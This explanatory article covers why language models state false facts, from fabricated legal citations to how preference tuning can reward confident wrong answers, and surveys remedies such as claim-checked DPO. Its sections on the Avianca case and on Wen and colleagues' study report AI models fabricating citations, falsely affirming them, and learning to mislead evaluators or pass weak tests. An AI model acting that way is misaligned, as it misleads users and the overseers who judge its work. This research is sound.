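# Getting factual accuracy from language models: what preference tuning leaves out, and what retrieval, tools and domain fine-tuning supply

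## What grounding means, and how a language model comes to state facts

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model learns facts from very large collections of text, and most of what a current model states about well-known matters is true. But producing a likely sentence does not involve looking anything up, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Grounding means basing an answer on a source or a computation that a reader can identify and check. It matters most where a wrong answer has serious consequences, as with a drug dose, a tax deadline or a legal precedent.

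The best-documented failures are in law. In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had only limited access to federal cases through his firm's research subscription, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reconstructs the exchange from the chat history. Schwartz first asked for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and ChatGPT gave him one without any case law. He then asked for specific holdings and more cases, and it supplied them. It attributed one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to three real federal judges, and gave it a docket number and a citation that leads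 to a different case. *Varghese* and at least five of the other cases did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that the commercial legal databases carried it.

Castel wrote that the fake opinions had wasted the other side's time and money and the court's time, and may have deprived the client of genuine precedents. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mostly for standing by the opinions after others had questioned them. In June 2025, in another case in the same court, counsel for Affable Avenue, a defendant in a trademark suit, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Two later submissions also contained false citations. In *Opinion and Order* (February 2026), the judge, Failla, struck the company's papers and entered default judgment against it because its lawyer kept filing citations without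 verifying them. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggested that the client's remedy was now presumably a malpractice suit.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of such cases, which held 2,334 of them in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry normally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, though a few entries involve AI use that nobody confirmed. The database therefore omits fabrications that nobody noticed. The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, and he told Robert that he does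 not think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the courts, but a court filing has an opponent with every reason to check each citation, and most applications of language models have no such reader.

### Three stages of training

Developers train a model like the one behind ChatGPT in stages, the longest of which is pretraining. At each point in an enormous corpus of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word that came next a little more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model, called a base model, as an approximation to the distribution of text in the corpus. Pretraining favors true statements only indirectly, to the extent that people write them more often than false ones. A model's parametric knowledge is the information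 it can produce from its weights alone, without a document or tool.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how facts get into a model's weights by training a small model of 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home town. No fact followed from any other, and the test sentences were worded differently from those in training, so a correct answer had to come from stored knowledge of that person. The model first learned the general spread of values, such as which universities occur and what dates look like. Its performance then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. It began to connect particular people with particular facts only after this plateau.

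As soon as the model could recall facts about people in its training data, it also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in the data. It was less confident about them than about people in the data, which offers some hope of telling recall from fabrication, but it was much more confident than a model with no information should be. This was a toy setting, and the training texts contained no examples of declining to answer. Still, the result suggests that the same mechanism produces both recall and fabrication, and that we should not expect a model to decline to answer when asked about something it hasn't learned.

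A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since exam papers list one after another. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example questions with written answers, usually a far smaller set than the pretraining corpus. From these examples, the model learns the form of a reply, which is to address the question, follow instructions and stop.

Preference tuning comes next, and it trains the model on judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict raters' choices by scoring each answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Both methods shift probability towards answers with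 qualities raters preferred, such as a clearer layout, a more helpful tone or a refusal of a dangerous request, and away from answers they disliked. Many developers now add further training with other kinds of reward, but these three stages are enough to show where facts mostly come from.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of models before and after post-training. They recorded a model's internal activations on a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France. They then ran the model on a false version, with Seattle in place of Paris, and swapped in the recorded activations one position at a time. A position carried the fact if the swap there moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the maps of these positions correlated at about 0.98 or higher between the base model and its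 tuned versions on every dataset, whether tuning had stopped after supervised fine-tuning or gone through all the stages. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones also changed little, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests did change.

Du and colleagues tested simple statements on fairly small models, and they mapped where facts are stored without listing which facts the models hold. They also found that tuned models develop some new representations alongside the old ones. Even so, the result fits the usual understanding that the later stages of training work mostly on knowledge already stored during pretraining. It also helps explain the evidence, cited by Kalai and colleagues, that RLHF and DPO reduce some false answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. On such questions the true answer usually appears throughout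 the corpus alongside the false one, so preference tuning can teach the model to favour it. If a dose appears nowhere in the corpus, the model has no stored answer for preference tuning to favour.

### Rare, recent and private facts

Parametric knowledge is strong on facts that many texts repeat. It is weak on three kinds of fact that professional applications need, each for a different reason.

Rare facts have the most developed theory. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain errors like this by comparing generation with a simpler task. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random, and sort them. A language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement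 as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible but false statements. With V as the set of valid statements, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err_IIV (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of statements that the sorter classifies wrongly. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it sorts as valid and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. For birthdays, each true date has 364 false alternatives, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. No pattern connects a name with a date, so the sorter can do no better than chance for a person who never appears in the training text. Then err_IIV approaches one half and the bound approaches 1, which means almost any date the model produces for that person will be wrong.

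The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result, helps predict how often a model will face such a person. The share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the probability that the next item will be one the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

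Fabrication is not inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound applies to models that fit the distribution of text well, which is what pretraining aims at. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the earlier paper that introduced the bound, also points out that the bound gives no statistical reason for inventing facts of a kind that tends to appear many times, such as references to articles and books. Published court opinions are presumably similar, so rarity is probably not the main explanation for *Varghese*. A likelier explanation is that Schwartz kept asking for holdings in favour of an argument when there may have been none.

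Pretraining stops at some date, and the model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. If a regulator changes a dosing limit the month after that date, the weights contain no trace of the change. They may still contain the old limit, learned from hundreds of pages that were right at the time. This kind of error is harder to spot than a randomly guessed birthday, because the model will tend to give the same number each time it is asked, and an ordinary web search may turn up pages that agree with it.

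Private facts, such as a hospital's own protocol, the terms of a customer's contract or a patient's blood result from this morning, are kept behind a login and were never in the training corpus. A model asked about them can still answer with a value of the usual type, such as a round number of milligrams for a drug. The closest experimental parallel is the people whom Zucchet and colleagues' model had never encountered, and the finding carries over fairly directly. Larger models and larger corpora will keep reducing the number of public facts that count as rare, but they help much less with facts that changed last month and not at all with private ones.

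### The pharmacy question

In a fictional example, a pharmacist asks a hospital pharmacy's AI assistant for the maximum daily dose of velmoracin for a 78-year-old woman with weak kidneys. Velmoracin, also fictional, is an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys.

The answer depends on three things. The first is the hospital's dosing document. The current version, from 2026, sets a ceiling of 500 mg a day for patients whose creatinine clearance, a measure of how quickly the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 mL per minute. The 2023 version allowed 1,000 mg. The second is the patient's own clearance, which somebody has to calculate. Her record shows a weight of 60 kg and a blood creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL. With her age and sex, the standard Cockcroft–Gault formula gives about 24 mL per minute, so the 500 mg ceiling applies. The third is knowledge of the field's vocabulary. The pharmacist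 may type "CrCl" or "renal dosing" where the document uses "creatinine clearance", and a system that confuses clearance with eGFR, a related estimate from a different formula, can pick the wrong row of the table.

This one question is enough to separate terms that people often run together.

**Factual accuracy** means that a statement agrees with the world. The current ceiling for this patient is 500 mg, so the answer "500 mg" is accurate even if a model guesses it without access to the document.

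**Faithfulness** is agreement with the documents the model was given, whether or not those documents are right. Suppose the system gives the model the 2023 version, and the model correctly reads off 1,000 mg. The answer is faithful but false, and it is twice the permitted dose. More careful reading would not have prevented the error, because the system supplied the wrong document.

**Grounding** lets someone catch this mistake. A grounded reply gives the ceiling along with the document, version and row it came from, and shows the creatinine value and the calculation behind the 24. The pharmacist can check each of these, and a 2023 date at the top of the page would reveal the mistake. The lucky "500 mg" came with nothing to check. A citation grounds a statement only if the source exists and supports the statement. Avianca's lawyers could not find the *Varghese* case, and in the Affable Avenue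 case the lawyer for another defendant also reported eight citations to real cases that did not contain the words the brief quoted from them.

**Hallucination** is the least precise of these terms. It means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The lucky 500 mg is true but unsupported, so it is a hallucination only if the test is lack of support. The faithful 1,000 mg is supported but false, so it is one only if the test is falsity. Published rates are ambiguous for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports two leaderboards. One, from the company Vectara, measures how often models add false information when they summarize news articles, and the 15 best models scored between 1.8% and 5.4%. The other, from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, asks models 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which they must answer from parametric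 knowledge, and 26 models scored between 22% and 94%. Stanford HAI warns that the scales are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis computes its rate over the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so 94% means that on those questions the model nearly always gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, not that 94% of all its answers were false.

**Abstention** is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. If the assistant says it cannot find a current limit for velmoracin, the pharmacist has to phone a colleague, whereas a confident answer of 1,000 mg could harm the patient. An assistant that always abstained would be safe but useless, so a test of an assistant has to count both wrong answers and abstentions.

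Different remedies fit different parts of the question. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, could supply the dosing document, provided that the collection holds the 2026 version and the search ranks it above other versions. Tool calls, structured requests that other software executes, could fetch the creatinine value from the patient's record and do the arithmetic. Domain fine-tuning, further training on pharmacy texts or questions, could help with the shorthand, though a large general model may well have learned most of it in pretraining. Preference tuning can give the pharmacist a short reply with the ceiling in the first line, whether or not the figure is correct.

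## Why training on human preferences does not make answers accurate

Preference tuning trains a model to give the answers people prefer, and people don't always prefer the true one. A rater usually has a few minutes and no source to check, and a wrong drug dose in a clear, well-organised reply looks the same as a right one.

### What a reward model learns

Much of the later work on RLHF follows a method that OpenAI researchers published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to tune GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

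The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the reward model's scores with the raters' choices. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising

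loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the pairs, where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Nothing in the loss refers to whether either answer is true. A false answer gets a low reward only if raters reject it, or if it resembles answers that they have rejected.

In the next stage the language model writes answers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to increase the average of

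r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability it assigned before this stage, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting point. DPO instead uses β log(π/π_ref) as the answer's reward, directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. This reward measures how much more probable training has made the answer. An error that raters miss therefore affects DPO in the same way as RLHF.

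### When raters miss the error

Suppose that a developer collects comparisons on dosing questions like the one about velmoracin. One answer is correct but hedged: the ceiling is probably 500 mg a day, and the pharmacist should confirm this against the current protocol. The other states flatly that the maximum is 1,000 mg, which is wrong. Raters spot the error with probability d, and then they always choose the correct answer. When they miss it they go by the manner of the reply, and they choose the hedged answer only 30% of the time. The share of comparisons that the correct answer wins is then

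d + 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.7d

The correct answer wins more than half of comparisons only when d, the chance that a rater catches the error, is above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If raters catch the error one time in ten, the correct answer wins 37% of comparisons, and the reward model that best fits the data scores it 0.53 below the false one. If they catch it half the time, the correct answer wins 65% and scores 0.62 above. Hiring more raters who catch the error only one time in ten does not help, because more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the 37%.

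Tuning can also turn a modest preference into a strong one. If training finds the exact optimum of the objective above, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e raised to their reward difference divided by β. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.53 multiplies the odds of answering 1,000 mg rather than 500 mg by about 200. Real training is less exact, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

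The break-even point depends on the 30%, which is an invented figure. It falls to 0.17 at 40% and rises to 0.44 at 10%. If raters who miss the error choose evenly, the true answer is favoured as long as some raters catch the error. The example also assumes that the true answer is the hedged one. With well-known facts, the true answer is often also the more fluent one, and preference tuning then favours it even if nobody checks.

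*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) therefore goes too far in describing RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". In the example, each percentage point increase in raters' detection rate adds 0.7 of a percentage point to the correct answer's share. The problem is with questions on which raters detect very little.

A more careful argument against relying on preference tuning for facts has three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. Raters cannot check much of what they compare. When they don't check, they prefer longer and more confident answers, and reward models trained on their choices give such answers higher scores. And a comparison adds no new document to training, so even an expert rater can only choose among answers that the model already produces. If the premises hold, preference tuning will help with facts that the model has learned and raters can recognise,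 but elsewhere it will have little effect or do harm.

### How much raters can check

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT were limited in the errors they could catch. They had instructions to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. Trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but agreement measures consistency, not accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Under these rules, a question about one hospital's dosing protocol would probably produce no comparison, or one based on something other than whether the dose was correct.

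Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge answers when they do have the source. They gave 35 experienced readers a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Even before any RLHF, they accepted 41% to 47% of the models' wrong answers, where guessing would have led them to accept about half. If they guessed with even odds whenever they missed the error, they spotted only 7% to 18% of the wrong answers, well below the break-even point in the example. The true rate was higher if they tended to approve when unsure.

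The study mainly aimed to find out how RLHF affects such figures. The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about stories like these, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers also tuned a coding model, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests.

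In all three set-ups, people approved more of the tuned model's answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose to between 65% and 70% for questions about the stories, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The tuned model argued for its wrong answers more consistently and supported them with more convincing fabrications, including invented statistics. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

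In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the experiment's code and found a serious weakness. Neither reward model for the story questions received the story, and the model being trained received only the opening, cut off after 482 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, the opening did not contain enough to answer the question. When they re-ran the training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Since it could rarely work out the right answer, it could earn reward only by making its answers sound right.

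Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason in writing before it answered. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they took the full story away again, the newer model learned little beyond chance. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In a reply in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues explained that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to reproduce the situation of people who have too little time to check a long source.

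The critics have the stronger argument about what the study can show about ordinary RLHF, and we can infer little about a commercial model from the size of the effects. But together the two experiments are a reasonable test of the rater example. Training produces correct answers when the judge has the story. Without it, the judge has almost no way to detect a wrong answer, and training either only makes the answers more persuasive or has no effect.

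Unlike the simple example, the second result also shows that a reward model, being a language model itself, may learn from the errors raters catch to mark down errors they would have missed. It can do this only if the relevant evidence is in its input or its weights. A hospital's private protocol would be in neither, so a pharmacy assistant is in much the same position as the model in the original experiment.

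This also matters when choosing a model. Developers advertise their models' ratings on sites like Chatbot Arena, where anonymous users may spend about a minute on a comparison, as Wen and colleagues point out. A high rank there is weak evidence that a model gets doses right.

### Length and confidence

People tend to approve flawed answers that are long or assertive, according to earlier research Wen and colleagues cite. In one case they describe, a reward model trained on votes from the question site Stack Exchange led a language model to write longer and worse answers.

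Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured how this kind of pressure affects factual accuracy. They used Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model that newer ones have long surpassed, so their figures are out of date, but few other studies measure a model at each stage of training. They first trained it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and then applied DPO. In the DPO stage, the model itself, rather than human raters, scored its answers for how well they followed the instruction, and the higher-scoring answer of a pair counted as preferred. The experiment therefore tests the effect of rewarding helpfulness in general, and only indirectly the effect of human raters' preferences.

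The researchers measured accuracy by asking for biographies of 183 people and computing FActScore, which splits a text into single claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that are correct. They measured helpfulness by having GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare answers to 805 varied instructions.

| Version of Llama-2 70B | Wins against the standard DPO version | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
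|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, with five sample biographies in the prompt | not measured | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After standard DPO | 50% by definition | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own tuned version | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| After FLAME's modified training | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

The judge preferred the standard DPO version to the supervised one in 73% of comparisons, but the DPO version's biographies were less accurate and 22% longer. DPO added about 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to each biography, so only about 30% of the added claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims in the supervised version's biographies. Presumably the shorter biographies already included most of what the model had learned about these people, and the added claims were guesses.

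The effect was milder on the other two test sets. On 241 fact-seeking instructions, answers grew by 64% and false claims per answer rose from 29.0 to 34.6, but FActScore also rose, from 38.6 to 41.6. On another 141 prompts, answers grew by 69%, FActScore fell from 54.4 to 52.9, and false claims per answer rose from 25.8 to 26.8. DPO increased the number of false claims on all three sets, although it also increased the share of true claims on one. The number of false claims matters more to the pharmacist, because any one of them could be about the dose.

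Llama-2-Chat is the version closest to commercial practice, because Meta tuned it on a large proprietary dataset. It did worst of all the versions on biographies, but its supervised training also differed from theirs, so its score does not show the effect of preference training alone.

Lin and colleagues also reversed much of the loss in accuracy. They had the model sort instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't. For the factual ones, they replaced the human-written answers in the supervised stage with the model's own. In the DPO stage, they added a second reward based on checking each claim in an answer against retrieved text, and they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The score rose to 47.9, partly because the model wrote less about obscure people, and helpfulness did not fall. Even so, the model's biographies contained more false claims than true ones.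 The second reward also relied on consulting documents, which ordinary raters mostly do not do.

The evidence that raters favour confident answers is less clear. DeVilling asserts that they penalise answers that admit uncertainty, but doesn't measure this, and InstructGPT is a partial counterexample. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that this made the model hedge too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The model could also accept a false premise. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer gave theories attributed to unnamed experts, then added that no hard evidence supported them.

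Instructions to raters can make preference training favour confident answers less, or even favour cautious ones. This does not by itself make the answers more accurate. A model that expresses the same caution about a 500 mg dose and a 1,000 mg dose does not help a pharmacist choose between them.

### What a comparison can teach

Suppose the raters are pharmacists who have the 2026 protocol open beside them and catch nearly every error. They can teach the model the right figure for velmoracin by choosing 500 mg whenever it appears, but only if the model sometimes proposes it. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, and it does not help with the next drug in the protocol, which has its own dose ceiling. The pharmacists would have to go through the whole document one comparison at a time, and start again when the hospital revised it.

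In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI similarly described the tuning as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. One reason it gave was that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining did. Many developers now spend far more on the later stages of training, but each human comparison of answers still provides no more information than it did then.

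One could try to get around this by putting new facts in the preferred answers. Lin and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with the smaller Llama-2 7B. The untuned model scored 39.1 on biographies, and 55.4 when given retrieved passages to work from. They then ran DPO with the retrieval-based biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers, so that training on each pair rewarded the more accurate text, as an ideal rater would.

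After this training, the model wrote without the passages, and its score fell to 23.5. False claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9, and true claims fell from 14.4 to 12.7. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to information in the preferred biographies that the model did not have. Supervised training on such texts also lowered its score, though by much less. The model learned to write in as much detail as if it had looked things up, and without the passages it had to make that detail up. The two sets of biographies may also have differed in style. If so, DPO could have pushed the model away from its usual way of writing, which may account for some of the drop.

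Ranking several of the model's own biographies by FActScore and using the best and worst as pairs worked better, raising the score to 41.6. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that preference tuning can bring out knowledge a model has but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. In both cases the training favoured the more accurate text, but it helped only when the model could have produced that text from its own knowledge.

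### InstructGPT and the model it came from

The best-known evidence in favour of preference tuning comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on tasks where the answer should only use information from a supplied text, such as summarization. InstructGPT made up content in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is a large improvement, but GPT-3 was a base model, while InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of training helped.

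OpenAI published figures for the stage in between:

| Model | Invented content on supplied-text tasks | Score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT, after RLHF | 17.2% | 0.413 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement in the first column, and RLHF then reversed part of it. Raters still preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model in 73% of comparisons, even though InstructGPT invented content more than twice as often. The raters may have had good reasons, since InstructGPT followed instructions better in other ways. The supervised model may also have invented less because it wrote less. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that very short answers explained why the same model produced so little toxic text.

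TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions, gives the opposite result. Supervised fine-tuning made no real difference to the score, while RLHF nearly doubled it. One column measures faithfulness to a source and the other measures factual accuracy. To catch invented content in a summary, a rater has to compare the summary with the source line by line, whereas many raters will recognise a popular myth at once. In terms of the earlier example, d is high for myths and probably much lower for small additions to a summary.

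Both results fit the argument, but neither closely resembles the pharmacist's question. Raters would not recognise a wrong maximum dose for velmoracin as they would a myth, and the model has no correct version stored. If the assistant has the dosing document, the closer comparison is the summary task, where RLHF made matters worse.

### Newer models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that hallucination will persist even in larger models trained on better data than InstructGPT and Llama 2. It uses a concept from economics, Berk–Nash rationalizability, which describes a learner whose available theories of the world are all wrong in some respect. The learner adopts the theory that best fits the feedback on its own behaviour, then acts on it. If every available theory treats approval and correctness as the same thing, confident invention wins approval,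 the approval supports the theory, and the behaviour continues. A larger reward for honesty may not break this cycle.

Their claim that such failures are structural necessities depends heavily on the assumption that the model cannot tell approval from correctness. The model may well be able to tell them apart for familiar facts, since Du and colleagues found an internal direction that separates true statements from false ones and that tuning hardly changes. The assumption is much more likely to hold for facts the model never learned.

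Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested more recent models. They applied standard DPO to seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using a public collection of preferences from human and model-based judges. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the factual reliability of each answer from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

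| Model | Hallucination rate before | After standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |

The rate went up in five models and down in two, which is evidence against the claim that preference tuning always increases hallucination. The two that improved were the only ones that started with rates above 40%. Perhaps their errors were crude enough for the judges to notice and reject, while the judges missed the better models' errors, but seven models are too few to establish this.

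Some of the increases, such as Qwen2.5-14B's, are very small, and a small judge model makes mistakes. Developers had already instruction-tuned all seven models, so the figures show only the effect of an additional round of DPO. None of the seven is close to the leading commercial models of late 2026, whose developers combine preferences with other kinds of reward.

The preference data itself seems to have been a large part of the problem. Chaduvula and colleagues swapped the labels wherever a false answer had been preferred to a true one, and gave extra weight to pairs with one true and one false answer. All seven models they trained this way hallucinated less than with standard DPO.

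## Training that rewards correct answers and admitted ignorance

The case against preference tuning is that raters miss errors. A developer can replace the raters with software that checks each claim, then train the model on the results with the same DPO or reinforcement learning. Several methods of this kind make models more accurate, which suggests that the problem lies in what the reward measures rather than in tuning itself. They help much more with some facts than with others.

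### Ranking answers by the claims that check out

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference pairs without human raters. Checking by hand was too slow, since professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one model-written biography. The method has four steps:

1. Llama-1 7B, a small model from Meta, writes several answers to each prompt. For training, it wrote ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
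2. The software computes each answer's FActScore, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a smaller model checking them against Wikipedia.
3. The software compares all the answers to a prompt in pairs and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.
4. Ordinary DPO trains a model on these pairs.

The researchers then tested the tuned models on 125 other people and 100 other conditions. These are the averages per answer for Llama-2 7B:

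| Version of Llama-2 7B | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: false claims | Medical answers: true claims | Medical answers: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own tuned version | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| After DPO on pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| After DPO on pairs ranked by model confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

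Tuning on answers ranked against Wikipedia more than halved the false claims and added true ones. The tuning data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the extra true claims must have come from what Llama 2 had learned in pretraining. This fits the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, in which DPO raised accuracy only when the model had written the preferred biographies without retrieved passages. Here too, a model had written every answer unaided, so Llama 2 mostly learned from the pairs to choose among claims that a similar model could know.

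The paper's abstract reports a 53% reduction in the biography error rate compared with Llama-2-Chat, but the results show a 47% reduction, with the share of false claims falling from 22.6% to 12.0%. Either figure is a large improvement for a small model.

The last row of the table comes from a variant that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and Llama 1 answers it twenty times. If 14 of the 20 answers give the same year, the claim scores 0.7. The method assumes that answers a model gives more consistently are more likely to be correct. The results support this to some extent, as the variant raised the share of true claims in medical answers from 63% to 71%.

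The same variant shows how a percentage can mislead. On Llama 1, it raised the share of true claims in biographies from 70% to 82%, slightly above the 81% that ranking by Wikipedia achieved, but it did so by making the biographies shorter. True claims fell from 13.5 to 9.7 and false ones from 6.5 to 2.4, while the version ranked by Wikipedia had 14.5 true claims. Choosing by percentage alone would favor the model that lost more than a quarter of its correct information. Similarly, a dosing answer that omits the maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys can contain only true claims and still be unusable for a pharmacist.

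The gains also shrank when Tian and colleagues started from a finished chatbot. Tuning Llama-2-Chat on biographies raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 77.4% to 82.1%, and tuning it on medical answers raised the share in its medical answers from 61.9% to 66.7%. When they tested each tuned version on the other subject, less than half of each gain remained. The version tuned on biographies reached 63.5% on medical questions, and its false claims per answer fell only from 6.69 to 6.66. A hospital could not count on a model tuned for accuracy on general subjects to be much more accurate about drugs.

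### Correcting the preference data

F-DPO, a method from Chaduvula and colleagues, corrects an ordinary collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. To create more pairs with one true and one false answer, a language model inserts plausible errors into copies of some true answers. After balancing the types of pair, the researchers had 45,000 pairs.

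They then swapped the labels wherever a false answer had beaten a true one, which in the dosing example would reverse the choice of every rater who preferred the flat 1,000 mg to the hedged 500 mg. The extra weight for pairs with one true and one false answer comes from a change to the loss. Write m for the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Standard DPO minimises

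loss = −log σ(βm)

whereas F-DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β(m − λ))

with λ set to 100 in the main experiments. For all other pairs, λ drops out and the loss is the standard one.

The margin λ matters because a pair has little effect on DPO training once the model clearly favours the right answer. Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to 1 − σ(βm). With β at 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, this weight starts at half its maximum and falls to about 5% by the time m reaches 30. With the margin, it is still above 99% at that point. Training therefore keeps separating true answers from false ones long after it has largely stopped working on pairs that differ only in style.

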